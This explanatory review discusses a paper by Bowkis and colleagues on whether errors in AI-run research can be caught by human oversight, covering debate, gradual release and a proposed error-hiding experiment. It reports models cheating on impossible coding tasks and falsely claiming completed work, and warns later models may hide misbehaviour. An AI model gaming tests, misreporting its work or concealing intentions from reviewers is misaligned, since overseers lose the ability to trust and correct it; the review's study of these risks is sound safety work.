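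Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in research done by AI systems to be harder to find than those in human research. AI systems can make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as giving a test a file name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. They can also write more papers than anyone can review carefully, and copies of one model are likely to share its blind spots. AI systems may eventually use arguments that people cannot follow.

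The authors doubt that existing oversight methods would solve the problem. Debate can break a large question into smaller ones, but some of those will still be matters of judgement on which experts disagree. The answers are also probabilities that depend on each other, and current methods cannot combine them satisfactorily.

Human researchers also make errors that go undetected, so a critic could reply that the question is whether AI-run research would be worse. Bowkis and colleagues give plausible reasons to think it would be, and the experiment by Wen and colleagues shows that people can find one model's errors harder to spot than another's. But Bowkis and colleagues do not compare undetected errors in AI and human research. They cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed a task in 29% of samples.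 The developers caught that behaviour, so these figures show that models produce misleading work but do not show that reviewers miss it.

The fourth step is also open to challenge. A developer can release a system gradually, and many of its failures will be harmless enough to learn from. The plan already assumes small steps between generations of models. Gradual release makes a disastrous first mistake less likely, but only if the system behaves in small trials as it would with more power. Bowkis and colleagues note that current models often make their misbehaviour easy to spot by stating their intentions, and that later models may not.

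A more practical reply is that reviewers could concentrate on a few decisive results. The paper objects that somebody still has to decide which results are decisive, and if an AI decides, its judgement would need checking. It suggests having an AI condense a large body of research into a few new studies, and scoring these by how well another AI can use them to predict the original conclusions. People could then check the new studies more carefully, though a mistake shared across the original research could still carry over into them.

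Developers could also limit AI-run research to questions on which they have tested people's judgement, much as engineers use Newton's physics only within the range where it is known to work. This would leave some questions unanswered, which is acceptable only if developers can make a system safe without answering them.

Experiments could settle part of the disagreement. Bowkis and colleagues propose having one team use an AI to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team, also with AI help, tries to find them. Several reviewers should check each paper separately, so that researchers can see whether the reviewers miss the same errors. If they do, approval from ten reviewers is not much stronger evidence than approval from one.
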